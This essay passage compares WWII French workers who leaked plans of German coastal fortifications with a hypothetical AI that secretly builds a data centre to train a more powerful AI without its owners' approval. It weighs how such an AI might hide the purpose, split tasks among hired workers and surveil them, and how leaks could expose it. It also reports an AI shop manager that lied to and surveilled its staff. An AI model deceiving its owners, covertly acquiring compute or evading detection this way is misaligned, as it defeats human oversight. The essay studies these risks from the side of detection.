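The SS murdered Stosskopf at the Natzweiler-Struthof concentration camp in Alsace on the night of 1 September, with other prisoners from the Alliance network. Fontaine and Neveu, in *The fall of the Alliance network*, put the number killed there that night at 107, while an SS officer gave 108 at his trial. In all, the Germans executed more than 400 members of the network, or more than one in eight if it had about 3,000 members, as its association believes. In July 1946 the French navy gave Stosskopf's name to the base at Keroman, where many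 people had known him only as a collaborator.

In Normandy the arrests became more frequent as the invasion approached. Europe Remembers' *Executions at Caen prison* reports that the Gestapo arrested more than 200 resistance members in the six months from December 1943. On 6 June 1944, as the Allies were landing a few miles away, the Germans shot 87 prisoners in the courtyard of Caen prison, and nobody has ever found their bodies.

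These figures include saboteurs and other resisters as well as people who reported on defences, so they are not a count of those who died for gathering construction plans. The arrests also affected the quality of the information, because they came in the months when the Germans were covering the beaches with obstacles and moving guns, and planners most needed someone to check the previous year's reports.

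### Workers under the bombs

Other workers died without having passed on any information. The raid on Lorient of 21 October 1942 reportedly killed 150 people, more than half of them German workmen and about 40 of them French. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes French people standing in the streets applauding the accuracy of the bombing. They apparently felt that the dead Frenchmen had brought it on themselves by working at the base for high wages. This judgment was harsh on contract workers who had few other ways to earn a living, and the bombs could just as easily have killed an informer.

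The German prisoner said that bombs had killed 200 apprentices in one workshop at St Nazaire and that their bodies lay in the rubble because there was nobody to remove them. He gave a round number from memory, so it may be too high. The worst case was Peenemünde, where the British raid killed about 500 foreign workers.

Whether informers were partly responsible for these deaths depends partly on what would have happened without their reports. The Allies knew without informers that U-boats used Lorient and St Nazaire, and would have bombed both ports anyway. They also had photographs and several other sources on Peenemünde. A worker who reported a small, well-hidden site that aerial reconnaissance had missed would have had more influence on whether bombs fell there, and more reason to fear for the people he worked with.

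### How much were the reports worth?

The largest claim is still Bedell Smith's, that the invasion would have been impossible without the French networks. His opinion carries some weight because, as Eisenhower's chief of staff, he had seen the intelligence as it arrived. But he was also praising allies who had suffered heavily, and he was crediting the networks for all their work, which included cutting railway lines and guiding airmen as well as describing bunkers.

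A sceptic can point out that the Allies had air photographs, decrypted messages and prisoners to question, and that they often already knew or suspected what a worker reported. The U-boat shelters support this view, as does the Duchez map, which was already two years old on D-Day.

Planners could not know which of their sources would fail. When the codebreakers could not read the U-boat cipher for most of 1942, Stosskopf's engineers were still walking round the berths twice a day. A report that agreed with a photograph could also make planners more confident. If photographs alone made an interpreter 80 per cent sure that a casemate was real, agreement from a builder who was right nine times in ten would raise this to about 97 per cent, provided that the Germans had not fooled them both. The increase mattered if a commander would risk his men at 97 per cent but not at 80.

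Bedell Smith's claim is too strong when applied to workers' reports, because the Allies could have landed without them, though probably with more casualties and more wasted bombs. The best evidence that a report from a building site changed a decision is a description that led the Allies to send an aircraft to Bois Carré. No known report on the Normandy beaches can be linked as clearly to an Allied action.

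## Would an AI-directed system that needs human workers leak?

The Germans could not fortify the coast without foreign workers, and a few of those workers told the Allies what they had built. An organisation directed by artificial intelligence (AI) might have the same weakness if it tried to build something in secret. AI can already plan a project and hire people for it, but it still needs people to do most building work.

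Small AI-run businesses already employ people. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a shop managed by Luna, an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal with little human supervision). Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. At Andon Labs' AI-run café, the AI advertised a barista job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026).

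The argument from the German building sites to AI has six premises:

1. The system needs human labour.
2. Workers learn something worth knowing.
3. Some of them are willing to tell.
4. They can reach an outsider.
5. An outsider exists who can act on the information.
6. The system cannot prevent this at a bearable cost.

Of the six premises, all but the fifth are necessary for a leak. Without the fifth, a leak could still happen, but it would change nothing.

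If each of the six premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If they were always true or false together, it would be 80 per cent. The figure for any real system probably lies between these, because the premises are not independent. An AI too limited to do without builders may also be too limited to watch them well, so the first and sixth premises will tend to be true together.

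### Why an AI needs people

Unlike the OT, which needed foreigners because it never had enough Germans, an AI needs people because it has no body and the law does not treat it as a person. The two full-time workers Luna hired for the shop are legally employees of Andon Labs, as Fortune notes, and the company's name is on the lease. An AI that put up a large building would need a company to sign the contracts, a bank to pay the builders and probably an insurer. People at those firms would know the project existed, even if the AI had misled them about its purpose.

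Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Those people can question or refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who have less influence over them as a result. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken this dependence everywhere by replacing workers and officials.

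Their argument is mostly about refusing to work rather than informing. A strike or a mutiny needs many people, but André Comps could copy the drawings of a ski site on his own. A workforce that would never strike might therefore still contain an informer. Unlike a strike, though, informing only stops the work if somebody else acts on the information.

### A data centre with a hidden purpose

On the coast, even an unskilled labourer learned a bunker's location and rough size. To see what a modern labourer might learn, suppose an AI directs contractors to build a 20,000-square-metre building with a 100-megawatt electricity supply. It tells them the building is a cold store for food, but it is actually a data centre where the AI will train a more powerful AI without its owners' approval.

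The electrician would probably be the first to realise that the building was not a cold store. A supply of 100 megawatts for 20,000 square metres is 5,000 watts per square metre, and a large cold store might need around 50. The AI could not give him a false figure, because he has to choose cables and switches that can carry the real load, just as the carpenter had to know where a bunker's doorways went.

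The haulier would learn how much equipment was going in. If computers use 80 of the 100 megawatts and each rack uses 100 kilowatts, the building needs 800 racks. At ten racks a lorry, that is 80 loads. An outsider who heard about the 80 loads could reverse the calculation, as an analyst in London could with cement, but would face a similar problem, because the answer depends on how much power each rack uses. At 50 kilowatts a rack, the same loads would mean only 40 megawatts of computers. Sealed crates would make the calculation harder, but the driver would still know their weight and where he had collected them.

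A construction planner orders the equipment and decides when each trade comes in, so he would know far more than either. He would see the whole equipment list before most of the equipment arrived. The best leaks of the war came from people in office jobs like his. Comps was a draughtsman, and Henri Brunet ran a copying workshop.

An AI would probably do the planning itself, however, so there might be no human planner to inform on it. It would probably also do the work of draughtsmen, clerks and much of a subcontractor's office. This is the biggest weakness in the analogy, because AI can replace the workers with the best access to information while still depending on those with less. An AI-directed site would be more likely to produce informers like Joseph Heronard, the labourer near Cherbourg who knew the concrete mix but probably misidentified the weapon.

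The same workers would learn more about the site's purpose if the AI were building a factory instead of a data centre, because factory machines are more specialised than racks of computers.

| | At the data centre | At a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | The total load, and so the kind of building | Which machines there are and what power each needs |
| Haulier | The number and weight of the racks | The machines, then the raw materials and perhaps the product |
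| Planner, if human | The full equipment list and timetable | The same, and so probably the product |

None of the workers would know what the data centre was going to compute. The same racks can answer customers' questions or train a new AI, and the wiring doesn't show which. Similarly, Allied investigators could not be sure what the building at Watten was for, even after it was captured and they had free access to it.

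The AI case also differs from Watten, because some Germans always knew what a site was for and a few of them talked. Roman Träger, who reported on Peenemünde, was a German soldier. If an AI had chosen the purpose itself and told nobody, there would be no human insider to betray it. The plan might still leak from the company that operated the AI, if someone there found it in the AI's records.

An outsider might not need to know a site's purpose to investigate it, though. The first description of the ski site at Bois Carré did not explain what the buildings were for, but it was enough for the Allies to send an aircraft. Similarly, a report that a supposed cold store had a data centre's electricity supply should prompt an inspection.

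### Dividing the work into smaller pieces

The Germans could not divide the work very finely, because the foremen and site offices that coordinated it had to know a good deal about it. An AI could coordinate thousands of small jobs itself and tell each worker only about his own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people, compares such an AI to the gang leader in a heist film, who alone knows the whole plan. The people it hired might not realise they were taking part in a crime.

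An online marketplace called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, collected all 303 jobs publicly listed there on 20 February 2026 for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Programs had posted 99 of them through the site's automated channels. A person may have been behind some of those programs, but workers could not have told, because the site labelled the employer as human on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 posted by programs. Workers saw a description of the task but nothing about its larger aim.

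The tasks revealed more than their labels did. One program offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and specified its dimensions, the positions of the screws and the holes for the cameras, so the designer almost certainly realised it was for a robot. Another job, which Krook quotes, was to bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30. The messenger would have known exactly where David was, even without knowing the reason for the errand. Physical work nearly always reveals a location, which was often the most useful thing an OT labourer could report.

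It is also doubtful that anyone could build something large this way. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures are not entirely consistent, but whichever are right, people had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the 12,049 places on offer. Only 14 of the jobs by the study's count, or about 25 by its percentage, required someone to be at a particular site. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cautions that nobody has yet repeated the findings on other platforms or over a longer period. Construction is also harder than errands to divide among strangers. An electrician who connects a transformer needs to know what is on the other end of the cable, because a mistake may electrocute the next worker.

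Dividing the work into small tasks would still make each worker's report less useful. The same survey warns that steps which look harmless one at a time may be dangerous in combination, so a marketplace that wants to block dangerous work has to consider tasks together. An outsider who hears from only one worker would also struggle to recognize the danger. During the war, analysts in London had to combine the reports by hand. Today an investigator could compare delivery records, photographs and workers' accounts using AI, the same technology that lets an employer divide the work.

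### Would anyone want to tell?

Conscription and the occupation gave OT workers strong reasons to inform, but most kept quiet. The electrician at the data centre would have much weaker reasons. He took the job freely, the pay may be good, and he thinks he works for an ordinary company. Even if he realises the building is not a cold store, he may assume the owner is hiding it from competitors. Companies often ask builders of data centres to sign confidentiality agreements, so secrecy alone would not make him suspicious.

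The Germans executed Brunet, but a builder in a democratic country who broke a confidentiality agreement would usually risk only his job and perhaps a lawsuit. Idle curiosity or a quarrel about overtime might therefore be enough to make him talk.

Working for an AI could itself cause resentment. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, classes Luna's false statements and its surveillance of the shop's staff as actual rather than possible harms. But staff can only resent an AI manager if they know they have one, and many would never find out if the instructions came through a human foreman or from an account labelled "human".

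The law may discourage workers from asking questions about their work. Krook explains that a worker's criminal liability probably depends on what he knew, since someone who unknowingly carries out part of another's crime is usually innocent. A worker who suspects something is therefore legally safer if he does not look into it. Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for workers who take on tasks whose risks are common knowledge. That would give them a reason to ask questions before they started. It could also scare workers who had already finished the job into staying silent, unless the law protected people who came forward.

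Many OT workers probably kept quiet because nobody asked them for information. A modern electrician can find a journalist or an official in a few minutes without waiting for a recruiter, so he only needs to think that what he has seen is worth reporting.

### Finding someone who can act

The electrician could also report much faster than anyone in the French resistance. Michel Hollard carried messages to Switzerland about once every three weeks, while a phone can send a photograph, with its time and location, in seconds. On this premise, the comparison with the war understates the chance of a leak, at least where people can use phones freely.

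Whether a report does any good depends on who receives it. OT informers could report to Britain, which the Germans did not control and which had an intelligence service and an air force. If a company's AI were secretly building a data centre in a democratic country, the electrician could go to the police, a regulator, a newspaper or the electricity supplier. If a government were using AI to build something secret on its own territory, he might have to find someone abroad. If AI systems or the people who controlled them had already taken over every government, there would be nobody left to tell. Everyone could then be in the position of the prisoners at the Mittelwerk, who knew a great deal about the V-2 but had almost no way to get a message out.

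Reports could become useless even if things did not go that far. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economic power can buy political influence, as it did for the tobacco industry for decades. A regulator might therefore receive an accurate report but be unwilling to act against a company the government relied on for revenue. They also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, which could leave the public with few ways to force a reluctant government to act.

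These scenarios are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several accounts of gradual disempowerment, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, or governments restricted AI before coming to depend on it, outsiders would still be able to act. They plainly can in 2026, so for now the fifth premise is fairly safe in democracies and much less safe elsewhere.

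An outsider would also have to pick out the right report. Suppose 1,000 data centres are under construction and one has a hidden purpose. Workers report something odd at 1 per cent of the ordinary sites, and have a 90 per cent chance of doing so at the site with the hidden purpose. This would produce about ten false alarms, and any given report would have about a one in twelve chance of being the right one. These figures are invented, but twelve inspections would cost far less than the Allies spent on bombing abandoned ski sites.

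Acting on a report also requires the right means. The Allies knew about the U-boat shelters at Lorient but had no bomb that could destroy them. A data centre is easier to stop than a bunker because it needs constant electricity, which somebody can switch off. But by the time inspectors arrived, the program they were looking for might be running on other computers, much as the Germans had moved the guns at Pointe du Hoc out of their concrete positions. A report made during construction, before the data centre had run anything, would therefore be much more useful than one made a year later.

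### Watching every worker

The Germans never had enough guards. Even one guard for every 20 workers adds 5 per cent to the number of people to pay and feed. If AI surveillance cost 10 cents an hour for each worker, and a worker earned $25 an hour, watching everyone would add 0.4 per cent to the wage bill. A program could also understand every language on the site.

A competent AI would also be more attentive than the Germans were, so much of what they leaked through carelessness would be harder to get past it. Brunet's two guards never counted his prints, but a program could easily have done so and would probably have caught him within weeks.

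But surveillance only helps if someone acts on what it finds. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, yet it let a staff problem continue for months. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, and recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told The Next Web that a human manager would probably have fired the employee much sooner. One shop is weak evidence, and an AI with something to hide might be stricter, especially a more capable one. Still, the case shows that an AI manager with cameras won't necessarily be vigilant.

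The worker also goes home each day. Cameras on the site might catch him photographing a switchboard, but he could still remember its rating and tell someone at home. To prevent that, the AI would have to monitor his house and telephone, or confine him to the site. The Germans confined workers at Peenemünde and on Alderney, where they had police powers and the SS. A company that confined its electricians would attract far more attention than the data centre itself would.

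Faster communication also helps a worker who leaks. Brunet took his copies to Paris only once a fortnight, which gave the Germans time to place an informer in his network and arrest him. Arresting him after the first leak could still prevent later ones. If one message is enough to expose the data centre, the AI has to stop the worker before he sends it, because catching him afterwards can only deter others.

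Tighter security also slowed German construction, which gave informers more time. An AI that coordinated the trades well could avoid some of that delay. If it could also watch every worker cheaply, the sixth premise would be much weaker than it was in 1943. But it is still difficult to keep hundreds of free people from talking about a large building in a country with a free press. They would probably reveal its location, size and type, but would be much less likely to reveal what the AI intended to do there.

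### How long the need for labour might last

All this depends on the first premise, and robots are improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 10 November 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts the robot made. If it made only 25 attempts and failed once, its true success rate could easily be as low as 80 per cent.

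A robot that reliably succeeded 96 per cent of the time would still need people. If the figure applies to each part and the robot handles 1,000 parts in a shift, somebody has to correct 40 mistakes, and that person is a potential witness. At 99.9 per cent, the robot would make one mistake per shift, and one person could look after dozens of robots. A few more percentage points of reliability could therefore remove most of the people from a factory.

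General-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. Artificial Analysis calls this version of the test a research preview. Even a model that did well might struggle on a real building site, where mud, rain and other people's mistakes make the work harder than in a simulated room or on a production line.

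The abilities builders need most are among those AI has been slowest to develop. In the RoboColiseum test, reported in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！*, four leading general models did well at following instructions and judging space. All four did worse than a model made for robots at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles.

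Such weaknesses may not last long. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robots, measured the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after a year without measurable progress. By late November, language models held the first two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed only for robots.

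Robots were still slow, however, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, in minutes and for about $12 each. That is half an hour's pay for a worker on $24 an hour, so unless the price fell further, hiring a person would often be cheaper for a job that took them only a few minutes, even if a robot could do it.

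Robots also have to be built in large numbers before they can replace a workforce. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If robots did 1 per cent of physical work and their capacity doubled at that rate, they would take nearly seven years to do all of it, assuming the total amount of work stayed the same. The early years might be slower, because people would still be building many of the robots, or faster, if companies converted existing factories as they have in wartime.

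In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide such an expansion into three phases. First AI directs human labour, then machines build more machines without people, and finally manufacturing achieves atomic precision. The comparison with the OT applies only to the first phase. They also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in expanding industry quickly. If those governments do, much of the AI-directed building could take place where workers would have the most trouble finding outside help.

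On the evidence of late 2026, large building projects will probably need human workers for at least a few more years. Counting on much longer would be rash, because a single autumn brought more progress than the whole year before it. The need will also decline gradually. Long before robots can do everything, a site that once needed 15,000 people might need only 150, mostly to repair the machines. If one person in 10,000 is willing to inform, the chance of finding at least one informer on the site then falls from 78 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. With 150 workers, about one person in 217 would have to be willing for that chance to reach 50 per cent.

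But the remaining workers would see more than most of their predecessors. A technician who repairs robots would have a reason to walk around the site, as Jacques Stosskopf's engineers did in the Lorient dockyard, and he might learn the whole layout within a few months.
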